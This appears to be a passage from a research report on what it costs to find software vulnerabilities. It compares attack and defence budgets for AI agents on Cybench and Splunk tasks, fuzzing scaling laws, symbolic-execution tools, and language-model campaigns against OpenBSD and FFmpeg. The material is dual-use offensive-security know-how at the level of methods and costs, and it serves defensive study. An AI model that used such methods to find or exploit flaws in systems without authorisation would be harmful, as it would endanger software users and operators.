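Security tasks showed much less sign of levelling off. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's 71 narrow tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had found no plateau in seven earlier models on cyber ranges. McFadyen and colleagues did find that two models plateaued on The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 probably because it got stuck early and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

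### Attack and defence at the same cost

Defensive work may respond differently from attack to a larger budget. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared the two in *Beyond Success Rate* under the same cost cap, usually $2.10 per run. They tested attack on Cybench, which has 39 hacking challenges with hidden flags. They tested defence on a public training exercise from the software company Splunk, in which the agent searches a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about two attacks. They ran each task three times, then recalculated the scores as if every run had stopped at $0.80.

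| Model | Attack: $0.80 cap | Attack: full budget | Defence: $0.80 cap | Defence: full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack improves with extra compute, while defence depends more on choosing the right searches. The results for Opus and DeepSeek fit this conclusion, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack. Memory of the exercise could also explain some of the flat defensive scores, because a model that already knows an answer does not need a larger budget to find it. The exercise is old and public, and Opus earned half of the points from the questions alone, without the logs.

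Doubling DeepSeek's spending cap on the defensive task from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, but its total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29, so the old cap can't have limited it much. A separate limit of 250 messages cut off 14 of its 93 runs at the higher cap. The small improvement is therefore only weak evidence that defenders gain nothing from spending more.

The attack results also depended on refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attack runs and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2%, although the date and possibly other conditions had also changed. Refused runs cost almost nothing, so in the first test Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge of any model.

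### The cheapest place to stop

A higher cap gives slow runs time to succeed, but it also pays for hopeless runs to continue. The best compromise depends on when successes arrive. Let F(B) be the chance that a run succeeds within B tokens, and c the price per token. A run stops when it succeeds or reaches the cap. The agent pays for token number t only if it has not yet succeeded, which has probability 1 − F(t). Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of tokens per run, the integral of 1 − F(t) from 0 to B. Multiplying this number by c and dividing by F(B) gives:

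expected cost per success = c × ∫₀ᴮ (1 − F(t)) dt / F(B)

Raising the cap by one token lowers this figure only if the extra token produces successes at a better rate than the average so far. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the two rates are equal:

F′(B) / (1 − F(B)) = F(B) / ∫₀ᴮ (1 − F(t)) dt

The left side is the chance of success from the next token, given that the run has not succeeded yet. The right side is the average number of successes per token under the cap. If the chance per token starts low while the agent explores the target, then rises and later falls, the cost per success first falls and then rises as the cap increases. It is lowest where the two sides are equal.

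The example below follows 100 invented runs at $1 per million tokens. For simplicity, every success comes at the end of its interval.

| Cap (tokens) | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each added success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2 | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| 10 million | 12 | $990 | $83 | $49 |
| 20 million | 30 | $1,870 | $62 | $49 |
| 50 million | 45 | $3,970 | $88 | $140 |
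| 100 million | 50 | $6,720 | $134 | $550 |

Of the five caps, 20 million tokens has the lowest average cost per success. At 10 million, the average is $83 and 88 runs are still going. Continuing them to 20 million costs $880 and brings 18 more successes at $49 each, which lowers the average to $62. Continuing the remaining 70 runs to 50 million costs $2,100 and brings 15 more successes at $140 each, which raises the average to $88.

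AISI varied the number of tokens and Irregular varied the number of turns, and both found the same U shape on their difficult tasks. AISI attributes the rise at high budgets to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it cannot solve.

In DeepSeek's attack runs on Cybench, the expected cost per success also rose with the cap, from $0.34 under the $0.80 cap to $0.48 under the $2.10 cap. The higher cap brought 12 more successes for another $18.45, or $1.54 each. The cost per solve that Kassianik and colleagues publish is three times the expected cost per success as defined here, because they divide the bill for all three rounds by the number solved in an average round.

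The token price c does not appear in the condition for the best cap, so cheaper tokens lower the cost of each success without changing the best cap. But if each run also has a fixed cost, such as paying a person to inspect the result, longer runs become more attractive because fewer are needed per success. A fall in token prices then raises the best cap.

The best cap, like the success rate, can differ between targets. Suppose an agent always breaks half of its targets after 5 million tokens and the other half after 40 million. At $1 per million tokens, a cap of 5 million gives a cost per success of $10, and a cap of 40 million gives $22.50. The lower cap is cheaper per success, but it will never break the harder half of the targets, however many times the agent is run.

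### One long run or many short ones

The same condition determines when an agent should restart. It should do so once its chance of success per token falls below the average for fresh runs. If that chance is still rising because the agent is learning about the target, restarting would lose what it has learned.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to programming and optimization problems in which agents can keep improving their solutions. At first, continuing a session improved results faster than independent restarts would have, but the advantage faded and eventually reversed. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. A 264-point lead corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons. This was a single puzzle and not a security task, but it shows that the best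 choice can lie between one long session and many short ones.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones at the same total budget, again outside security. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the share of solved tasks from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting helped only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below that, each short run ended too early. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one on TerminalBench.

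Feedback can make a longer run more valuable. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens per task, independent attempts solved 80%, compared with 58% for an agent that revised its work in response to feedback. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 78% and the revising agent 93%. These budgets are tiny for security work, where the revising agent might need a much larger budget to pull ahead, or might never do so.

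CyberGym shows again that repetition helps less when targets differ in difficulty. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced two thirds of the CyberGym flaws in 30 trials, but it would have reproduced almost all of them if each had a 28.9% chance in every trial. In a separate test, it found new vulnerabilities in 5% of cases with one trial and in just over 33% of projects with 30. A 5% chance for every project in every trial would have raised the second figure to about 79%. Using many short runs also requires a way to recognize the one that worked. Running an exploit usually shows whether it works, but a written report of a suspected flaw needs a separate check.

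### Which cap an evaluator should use

The cap that gives the lowest cost per success can be too low to show what a model can do. In the invented example, that cap is 20 million tokens, and it misses 20 of the 50 runs that succeed by 100 million. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. If the range is still growing when the evaluation ends, the result is only a lower bound. Irregular proposes basing the cap on what the relevant attackers can spend, which would make it low for an amateur and very high for a state. The number of repeats is a separate choice, and AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing only where the estimates remain uncertain.

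An evaluator can use one set of long runs to calculate the success rate and cost at every lower cap, if the records show how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. Kassianik and colleagues calculated their $0.80 results this way. However, the agents had no information about their budget, and an agent told that it had only $0.80 might plan its work differently.

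## What fuzzing and symbolic execution cost

Fuzzers need little supervision, so the cost of their findings depends mainly on how much machine time each new flaw takes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) estimated how this time grows once a fuzzer has found the easy flaws. They concluded that finding the same flaws in half the time takes twice as many machines, but that each additional flaw found within a fixed time multiplies the number needed.

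### Böhme and Falk's experiment

Böhme and Falk collected just over four CPU-years of data (a CPU-year is one processor running for a year) from almost 300 open-source programs.

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
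| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours, or 90 days for libxml2 | 10 |

The fuzzers LibFuzzer and AFL both keep inputs that reach new code. LibFuzzer tests one component at a time, while AFL runs the whole program. The ten 90-day runs on libxml2 account for about 60% of the machine time.

Böhme and Falk simulated large numbers of machines by rescaling time. If one machine took 64 minutes to find a flaw, they assumed that 64 machines would take one minute. This assumes that every machine can use the others' discoveries immediately. Real machines lose time sharing discoveries, so Böhme and Falk regard their results as a lower limit on the cost.

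The first law is that each doubling of the number of machines adds about the same number of new flaws, or newly covered pieces of code. On the test suite, a linear fit of extra vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. Some results were worse than the law predicts. For example, AFL covered no more of the network analyzer Wireshark with 64 machines than with eight.

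The second law concerns repeated discoveries. One machine took an average of 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of vulnerabilities in the test suite, and 512 machines took less than a minute. But this follows directly from the rescaling, because 5 hours and 40 minutes divided by 512 is 40 seconds. The first law, that the number of discoveries grew with the logarithm of the running time, has more empirical content because it depends on when the fuzzers made those discoveries.

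Sharing discoveries mattered a great deal. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their inputs did little better than 32 simple fuzzers that ignored coverage. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that an optimized parallel fuzzer sped up by a factor greater than the number of machines, and suggests that this might undermine the law. Such a speedup would lower the cost, but new flaws could still become exponentially more expensive to find. If k machines did the work of k^1.2 machines, each doubling of machines would add 20% more flaws than it would without the speedup, but that number would stay the same from one doubling to the next.

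### Why each new flaw costs more

The explanation comes from a statistical model that Böhme introduced in *STADS* (2018). It applies to a simple fuzzer that draws every input at random in the same way. Let pᵢ be the chance that one input triggers flaw i. The chance that n inputs all miss the flaw is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of flaws found is:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a program has six flaws, each ten times harder to trigger than the one before. The table shows the chance of finding each flaw under three budgets.

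| Chance per input | 1 million inputs | 10 million inputs | 100 million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 thousand | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected flaws found | 1.74 | 2.74 | 3.74 |

Each tenfold increase in inputs exposes one more flaw. Starting from 1 million inputs, the first extra flaw takes 9 million more inputs and the second takes another 90 million. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million inputs, these two flaws cost $9 and $90 to find.

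The same result holds whenever the flaws are spread evenly over a wide range of ln p, the natural logarithm of p. Let D be the number of flaws per unit of ln p. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), which gives:

dS/d(ln n) ≈ D × ∫ n e^(−pn) dp ≈ D

The integral is close to 1 as long as some flaws are much easier to trigger than 1 in n and others much harder. Each doubling of n then adds about D × ln 2 flaws, however large n already is. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to rediscover the same flaws, because S depends only on the total number of inputs.

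The law depends on this spread in difficulty. If a program had 100 flaws that were all equally hard to trigger, a fuzzer would find almost nothing for a long time and then find most of them at about the same time. Böhme and Falk acknowledge this exception, but infer from their straight lines that real flaws differ widely in difficulty. Simulations with widely spread probabilities gave similar lines.

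But straight lines over a limited range do not establish exponential cost. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the discovery rate of simple fuzzing as falling according to a power law. If the rate falls as 1/n, where n is the amount of fuzzing, the number of flaws found grows logarithmically and the cost of finding more grows exponentially. If the rate fell a little more slowly, the number of flaws might grow as n^0.15. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines, that curve would fit a straight line with an R² of about 98.6% from 1 to 256 machines, the widest range in Böhme and Falk's tests on vulnerabilities. This matches the fit they report, but the two curves give very different forecasts for millions of machines.

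### A defender with 2.5 million machines

Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with a hypothetical case. Google has been fuzzing its software on 25,000 machines and has found nothing new for a month. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. They conclude that an attacker running the same fuzzer for a month on 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding an unknown critical bug, and that one with 250 million machines would find five or fewer.

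The 15% does not follow from the other numbers. A hundredfold increase is 6.64 doublings, so five bugs per hundredfold increase means 0.75 per doubling. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of finding at least one bug in a doubling is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%. If exactly five bugs will be found over the next hundredfold increase, each has a 15% chance of being found in the first doubling, and the chance that at least one is found then is 56%. The paper does not derive its figure, but log 2 / log 100 is 0.15, which would be the right answer for one bug per hundredfold increase, or for one particular bug out of the five.

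There is a further problem, because the calculation treats the attacker as continuing where the defender stopped. An attacker who starts a separate search tries different random inputs and can trigger flaws that the defender missed by bad luck. In the simple model, the defender's n inputs and the attacker's m inputs have the same effect as one search with n + m inputs. The attacker's expected number of new flaws is therefore S(n + m) − S(n). At five flaws per hundredfold increase, this gives:

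| Attacker's machines, relative to the defender's | Expected new flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.10 | 10% |
| Equal | 0.75 | 53% |
| Twice as many | 1.19 | 70% |
| 100 times as many | 5.01 | 99% |

An attacker can have a fair chance of finding a flaw without outspending the defender, but finding many flaws is still very expensive. At an assumed $20 per machine per month, the defender spends $50 million, or $10 million per flaw, while an attacker with 250 million machines spends $5 billion, or about $1 billion per flaw. If discoveries grew as n^0.15 instead, the attacker's hundredfold increase in machines would find about ten new flaws rather than five, at about $500 million each.

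The law also assumes that everyone uses the same fuzzer. Security researchers who commented on the paper pointed out that better ways of generating inputs can cut the cost of finding a particular flaw by orders of magnitude. A fuzzer that raised every pᵢ tenfold would have the same effect as ten times as many machines, which is one extra flaw in the example above. A fuzzer that worked differently could help much more, because it might need only a few thousand inputs to trigger a flaw that another fuzzer triggers once in a billion.

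### What industrial fuzzing costs

Google's fuzzing gives a rough idea of the average cost per bug. Böhme and Falk report that Google had fuzzed software on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in open-source projects. If the fleet stayed the same size throughout the 45 months to September 2020, each bug took about 3.5 machine-years. At an assumed price of 1 to 5 cents per machine-hour, each bug cost roughly $300 to $1,500.

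Most of these bugs were probably not vulnerabilities. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017), a progress report on the service's first five months, lists just over 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. If the same share applied to the whole operation, each potential vulnerability would have cost about $1,200 to $5,800 in machine time. These are averages over easy and hard flaws, so they are a poor guide to the cost of finding the next one. The service ran 10 trillion inputs a day, which comes to almost 6 trillion inputs for each potential vulnerability.

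The cost of fuzzing includes labor as well as machine time. Someone has to write the code that passes generated inputs to the software under test, and a person with no interest in the project may want to be paid for it. SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid more than $600,000 to over 65 contributors for adding projects to OSS-Fuzz, an average of about $9,000 each. Google had also raised the maximum reward for a new project to $30,000.

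More recent studies measure effort in fuzzing sessions. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined 1.12 million sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second in 20%. By the 26th session the share had fallen below 5%, and over roughly the next two thousand sessions the median was 2.2%. It therefore took about three sessions at first, and about 46 later, to get one that found a bug.

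That decline is much slower than Böhme and Falk's law would suggest for a program that never changes. If the rate fell as 1/n from 36%, it would be about 1.4% at the 26th session and below 0.02% at the 2,000th. The comparison is rough, because Shirai and colleagues counted projects with at least one bug, not the number of bugs. The most likely reason is that developers keep adding flaws. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found. A fuzzer can therefore keep finding bugs in code that developers are still changing, even if more fuzzing of the old code would find almost none.

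In *Raise or Check?*, Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) tried to direct extra fuzzing to the days when developers were most likely to have added a vulnerability. They trained a model on code changes and past fuzzing results from 15 projects, and simulated several ways of deciding how many extra sessions to run on each day the model flagged as risky. The table shows three of these methods, tested on 968 known vulnerabilities.

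| Strategy | Extra sessions | Vulnerabilities found | Sessions per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 11,084 | 121 | 92 |
| Median | 35,925 | 209 | 172 |
| Random number of sessions | 188,985 | 278 | 680 |

Returns diminish faster than the averages suggest. Moving from simple regression to the median strategy finds 88 more vulnerabilities, each requiring 282 sessions. Moving from the median strategy to the random strategy finds another 69, each requiring more than 2,200 sessions. The simulation assumes that a vulnerability that took OSS-Fuzz 100 days to find would have taken exactly 100 extra sessions, so the figures are better for comparing strategies than for setting a budget.

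It is hard to put a price on a session in either study. Both describe a typical session as about ten minutes long, but if Google's 25,000 machines worked only for the about 1,300 projects now in OSS-Fuzz, each project would have 19 machines running all day. The true computing time per session could then be roughly 2,700 times ten minutes.

Delay also harms the defender. Earlier research cited by Kato and colleagues found that the median time from a bug's introduction to its fix in OSS-Fuzz was 324 days, although developers usually fixed bugs within about two days of detection. For most of that time, an attacker could run the same fuzzer on the same public code. Under Böhme and Falk's second law, doubling the computing power would halve the time needed to find the same flaw.

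### When a defender should stop

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a blog post on the mathematics of fuzzing, weighs the cost of further fuzzing against the cost of the flaws that remain. Let U(N) be the number of bugs found after N inputs, B the total number in the product, C the cost of setting up the fuzzer and Y the cost of handling each bug. T is the cost of responding to a vulnerability that outsiders discover, and q the chance that the company will have to respond to any given bug. Then:

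total cost = C + cost of running N inputs + Y × U(N) + q × T × (B − U(N))

Further fuzzing lowers this total as long as:

cost of finding the next bug + Y < q × T

The post gives no dollar amounts, so the figures in this example are invented. If responding to a vulnerability costs $100,000, the company has a 10% chance of having to respond, and handling a bug internally costs $1,000, then finding the next bug is worth up to $9,000. If the first bug costs $100 to find and the cost doubles with each bug, the company should stop after the seventh, which costs $6,400, because the eighth would cost $12,800.

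An attacker can use the same rule, replacing q × T with the expected gain from an exploit. If each flaw is worth $100,000 to the attacker and needs no other work, the eighth, ninth and tenth flaws are worth finding because they cost $12,800, $25,600 and $51,200. The attacker may also have to repeat the search for the first seven, which cost the defender $12,700 in total. Microsoft concludes that attackers with state funding and no need to make a profit will search longer than companies that stop when fuzzing no longer pays. But in this example, an attacker who values each flaw 11 times as much as the defender does finds only three more.

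Applying the rule requires forecasting the cost of the next bug. STADS uses methods from ecology to estimate how much more a fuzzer would find with a given number of further inputs. Microsoft argues that such forecasts work only over short or medium periods. If a product has one group of bugs that are easy to trigger and another that are much harder, the results can look complete once the fuzzer has found the first group, and the data would not reveal the second until the fuzzer had run for much longer.

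A limit on the remaining risk can also sound safer than it is. STADS gives the example of a client who wants each input to have at most a 1 in 100 million chance of finding a vulnerability. In 2017, OSS-Fuzz ran 10 trillion inputs a day across all its projects, or about 116 million per second. An attacker who ran inputs that fast on one program would find the first vulnerability in about a second on average, if the true chance were exactly at the limit.

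Microsoft also recommends spending on different fuzzers before longer runs. It says a new fuzzer only a few lines long can find many good bugs in a product that a sophisticated fuzzer has already tested at length, and it expects twelve fuzzers running for a month to find more than one running for a year. Using different fuzzers lets the defender cheaply avoid the exponential cost, but an attacker with an unusual fuzzer gains the same advantage.

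### MergePoint and the 28-cent bug

Symbolic execution uses more computation per input than fuzzing but is meant to need far fewer inputs. Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*, illustrate the problem of too many paths with a seven-line program that reads 100 characters, counts the letter B and fails if there are exactly 75. Each character can be a B or something else, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ paths. Four existing tools failed to find the bug within an hour.

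Their own system, MergePoint, found it in 47 seconds. It first follows one path at a time, as earlier tools did. When it reaches a simple enough stretch of code, it combines all the paths through that stretch into one formula, which it passes to the solver. It returns to single paths when it meets something harder to represent, such as a call to the operating system.

Combining paths moves much of the work to the solver. On a set of 1,023 programs, the solver's share of the running time rose from 19% to 63%, and the share of analyses that ran out of time rose from 1.2% to 6.4%. But MergePoint found 148 bugs with paths combined, compared with 76 when it followed each path separately, though it missed 13 of those 76.

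Avgerinos and colleagues then ran MergePoint on 33,248 programs from Debian Linux, for less than 15 minutes per program in each experiment. It produced about 2.4 million crashes, which they reduced to 11,687 distinct bugs in 4,379 programs. In 224 cases, the input overwrote the instruction pointer, which determines what code the processor runs next. They confirmed working exploits for 152 of these.

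The paper states that each unique crash would have cost $0.28 on Amazon's cloud service. This is an estimate based on renting similar machines, since the experiments ran on the researchers' own cluster. At that rate, finding 11,687 bugs would have cost about $3,270.

The amount of computing behind the estimate is uncertain. The paper's text gives 18 CPU-months, which would imply a price of about 25 cents an hour, but its results table lists a total run time of 235.6 million seconds, or about 7.5 CPU-years. If all of that time had to be rented at the same hourly price, every cost would be five times as high.

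| Stage | Count | Cost each, 18 CPU-months | Cost each, 7.5 CPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct crash | 11,687 | $0.28 | $1.39 |
| Overwritten instruction pointer | 224 | $15 | $73 |
| Confirmed exploit | 152 | $22 | $107 |

Even the higher figures are very low, but they omit the work of building MergePoint and handling its results. Avgerinos and colleagues report that finding the right developers and disclosing the bugs responsibly took up most of their time. Debian had fixed 162 of the 1,043 crashes they had reported. The count of distinct bugs may also be too high, because it treats crashes as different if they occur through different sequences of function calls, and one flaw can cause several such sequences.

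The cost per exploit is also a poor guide to the cost of attacking a well-defended product. MergePoint searched programs from across a whole operating system, and its results included flaws in obscure tools that an attacker may have no way to reach. At least 29 of the programs lacked modern defences that their maintainers later enabled. An attacker who needed a flaw in one particular program could not expect to find it for $22, and might find nothing however much they spent.

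### Microsoft's SAGE

Microsoft used symbolic execution on a larger scale, to test how Windows and Office read files. Its tool, SAGE, starts with a valid file and records the conditions the file meets as the program reads it. SAGE then reverses these conditions one at a time and uses a solver to find a new file that would make the program take the other branch. It tests the new files, ranks them by how much new code they reach, and repeats the process with the best one.

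*Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar) reports that SAGE ran for more than 500 machine-years between 2007 and 2013, on an average of 200 machines every day. An earlier version of the paper put the total at more than 400 machine-years by 2012. SAGE found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran it last, so static analysis and ordinary fuzzing had already missed those bugs.

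Microsoft did not reveal how many crashes SAGE found, so nobody outside the company can calculate a cost per bug, but the computing cost can be compared with the cost of a patch. Bounimova and colleagues write that a security patch for more than a billion computers can cost millions of dollars. At an assumed $1,000 per machine-year, all 500 machine-years would have cost $500,000, less than one such patch. The salaries of the people who built and ran SAGE would add to this. SAGE also needed maintenance. In one round of testing, 62% of about 300 runs had failures in symbolic execution, mostly because Microsoft's compiler had changed.

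In one example, SAGE took 3,698 seconds to analyze a large Office application reading a 47-kilobyte file and produced 2,980 new test files, or one every 1.2 seconds. The OSS-Fuzz programs in Böhme and Falk's experiment ran more than 1,000 inputs per second. A fuzzer at that speed could try over 1,200 inputs in the time SAGE took to generate one, although it would run much more slowly on an Office application. The SAGE example was also unusually demanding, since about 95% of SAGE's analyses spent less than 200 seconds creating conditions and less than 200 seconds solving them.

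Symbolic execution is therefore a poor way to find flaws that random changes trigger easily. But it takes much less computing time than fuzzing to get past exact checks like the 32-bit equation described earlier. A fuzzer trying 1,000 random values per second would need about 50 days on average to pass that check. This supports Microsoft's practice of running SAGE after methods that need less computing time.

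SAGE also had diminishing returns. During 23 days of testing on about 200 programs, it found the most new kinds of crash in the first few days, with smaller peaks on days 13 and 21.

### What these methods miss

A fuzzer cannot find a flaw in code that its inputs never reach. Shirai and colleagues found that the amount of code OSS-Fuzz executed in the cryptographic library mbedtls stayed almost constant over more than 2,000 reports, while the library kept growing. They also cite a study in which 62% of the obstacles that stop fuzzers from reaching new code came from the code connecting the fuzzer to the program. More machines would do little to remove these obstacles. A developer has to write better connecting code, and figures for machine time leave out the cost of that work.

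A fuzzer can miss some flaws even when it is running on the program that contains them. In Böhme and Falk's experiment, LibFuzzer found one known vulnerability within 20 seconds in all 20 runs, but never found those in the font library HarfBuzz and the color library Little CMS in runs of up to six hours.

Symbolic execution can get past checks for exact values but struggles with loops, floating-point arithmetic and calls to outside software. The flaws it can find also depend on how much of the input the researcher allows to vary. In most of the Debian experiments, MergePoint varied at most 24 bytes of a file, so it could not find flaws that required more bytes to vary. In more than a quarter of the programs, it never reached a branch that depended on the input. SAGE discarded some conditions to save time and could lose a path to a real bug as a result.

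Both methods also need an oracle, which is a way to tell when an input has triggered a bug. MergePoint counted a bug only when an input crashed the program, and SAGE used a checker for memory errors. Neither setup would detect a program that shows one customer another customer's records, because the program keeps running normally. A developer would first have to write a machine-checkable rule stating who may see which records. Without that rule, a larger budget would not help either method find the flaw.

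## What it costs language-model agents to find flaws

An agent can find flaws that a fuzzer's inputs never reach, but every token it uses costs money. *SoK* draws on about 2,600 public records of flaws credited to language-model systems, and few of these discoveries have a published cost. The published model costs range from about $6 to $500 per finding, partly because the campaigns count findings at different stages.

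### Mythos Preview on OpenBSD and FFmpeg

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes searches that Anthropic ran before announcing the model in April. Each agent had a project's source code, an isolated machine to run it on and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. To keep the agents from reporting the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each one a different file to concentrate on. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and the searches began with the highest-rated ones. A final agent read the reports and filtered out minor problems.

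About a thousand runs searching the OpenBSD operating system for flaws cost under $20,000 in total. The most critical result was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP. The runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, each cost at most about $500 on average.

The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, the expected cost of finding it would be $20,000. With only one success, the 95% confidence interval for that cost would be about $3,600 to $790,000.

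Even this range assumes that the runs were alike, but the agents were looking at different files. Any agent assigned to the right file may have been able to find the flaw, in which case a second $20,000 campaign would probably find it again, or the agent that found it may have been lucky. The published totals fit both explanations. A price of $50 is realistic only for someone who already knows where to look, such as an attacker who has read the patch.

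Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. The agents found the 16-year-old vulnerability mentioned earlier and several other important ones, three of which FFmpeg's developers had fixed by the time Anthropic published. The agents could check suspected flaws with a memory-error detector, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive among the FFmpeg results. But the detector confirms only that a memory error is real, and the researchers thought the 16-year-old flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so an attacker might have gained little from it.

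Both totals leave out human labor. Anthropic hired outside experts to validate every report before sending it to maintainers. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. Anthropic has not published what these reviews cost.

### Cheap models for reading, stronger ones for proof

Revelio, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, divides the work between two models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, reads every source file and suggests possible memory errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tries to build an input that triggers each of the most promising ones. Revelio reports a flaw only if a memory-error detector confirms it when the program runs again on that input.

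In *Revelio*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their system on seven open-source projects that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for five to eight years. The scans cost $300 in total and found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities, or about $16 each. The researchers validated all 19 by hand, and maintainers fixed ten within about two weeks. The team's blog post on *Revelio* gives the same total cost but describes nine projects and 14 manually confirmed security issues, or about $21 each.

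Confirming suspected flaws cost more than suggesting them, with Sonnet accounting for 72% of the bill even though it worked on only a small share of Haiku's suggestions. Five flaws in the image library libheif cost about $6 each, while the single flaw in the network program DNSMasq cost $51.

The $300 does not cover the researchers' time for building Revelio or reviewing its results. The researchers set aside 16 confirmed bugs of a type that rarely has serious security consequences, and reported them as ordinary bugs. Revelio also relies on connecting code that these projects already had from years of fuzzing, which somebody would have to write first for other projects.

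Hou and colleagues also compared Revelio with general coding agents on 100 programs from CyberGym. To save money, they told every agent which file contained the known flaw. Each total cost below is the cost per flaw multiplied by the number of flaws.

| Agent | Confirmed flaws | Cost per flaw | Total bill | False share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorcar with Opus 4.7 | 31 | $6.27 | $194 | 28% |
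| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 39 | $8.96 | $349 | 60% |
| Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.7 | 55 | $16.20 | $891 | 49% |
| Revelio | 175 | $9.10 | $1,593 | 0% |

Sorcar has the lowest cost per flaw but found the fewest flaws. Revelio cost about $1,400 more and found 144 more flaws, at just under $10 per additional flaw. Revelio is therefore the better choice for a defender who wants to find as many flaws as possible, despite its higher cost per flaw. Even when given the right file, Revelio missed 31 of the 100 known flaws.

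The security startup depthfirst searched FFmpeg after Anthropic and Google's Big Sleep team had already done so. According to depthfirst's *Twenty One Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, the company did not have access to Mythos and wanted to see what it could find with available models. It found 21 flaws. The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* reports the company's estimate that the search used $1,000 of computing, or about $48 per flaw. Anthropic spent ten times as much on FFmpeg but did not say how many flaws it found in total, so the two costs per flaw cannot be compared.

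### Reducing what the model has to read

Conventional code analysis can reduce costs by selecting which code the model examines. *OpenAnt* (2026) reports spending $1,461 on eight projects, after a filter removed functions that outside input could not reach. Nearly three quarters of the money went to assessing how exposed the remaining functions were. Without the filter, that step alone would have cost about $23,700.

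*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write pattern detectors based on known vulnerabilities. The detectors scan new projects without model calls, and agents then try to prove that the flagged code is vulnerable. A test environment checks each proof by testing whether the agent has gained something an attacker would want, for example by reading a random secret it should not have access to. One scan of 50 widely used projects cost $2,828.

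| Stage | Count | Total bill divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a detector | 17,574 | $0.16 |
| Flaw demonstrated | 1,212 | $2.33 |
| Attack demonstrated | 510 | $5.55 |
| CVE assigned so far | 12 | $236 |

A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. The $236 figure is likely to fall, because the team had selected only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure. The other figures could rise if reviewers reject some of the automatic proofs. The averages also combine very different costs. Each demonstrated attack cost $1.26 in vLLM, a program for running language models, and $153 in the operating system FreeBSD. The scan of QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, cost $148 and produced no demonstrated attacks.

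Shakevsky and colleagues compare Antiproof's $612 bill for OpenBSD with Anthropic's $20,000 and describe it as 33 times lower. The comparison favors Antiproof because its bill omits the one-time cost of building the detectors and the human work of reviewing the test environments. The researchers had also studied more than 400 past vulnerability reports from the projects they evaluated, and they already knew what Anthropic had found. Detectors built from known patterns may miss new kinds of flaws.

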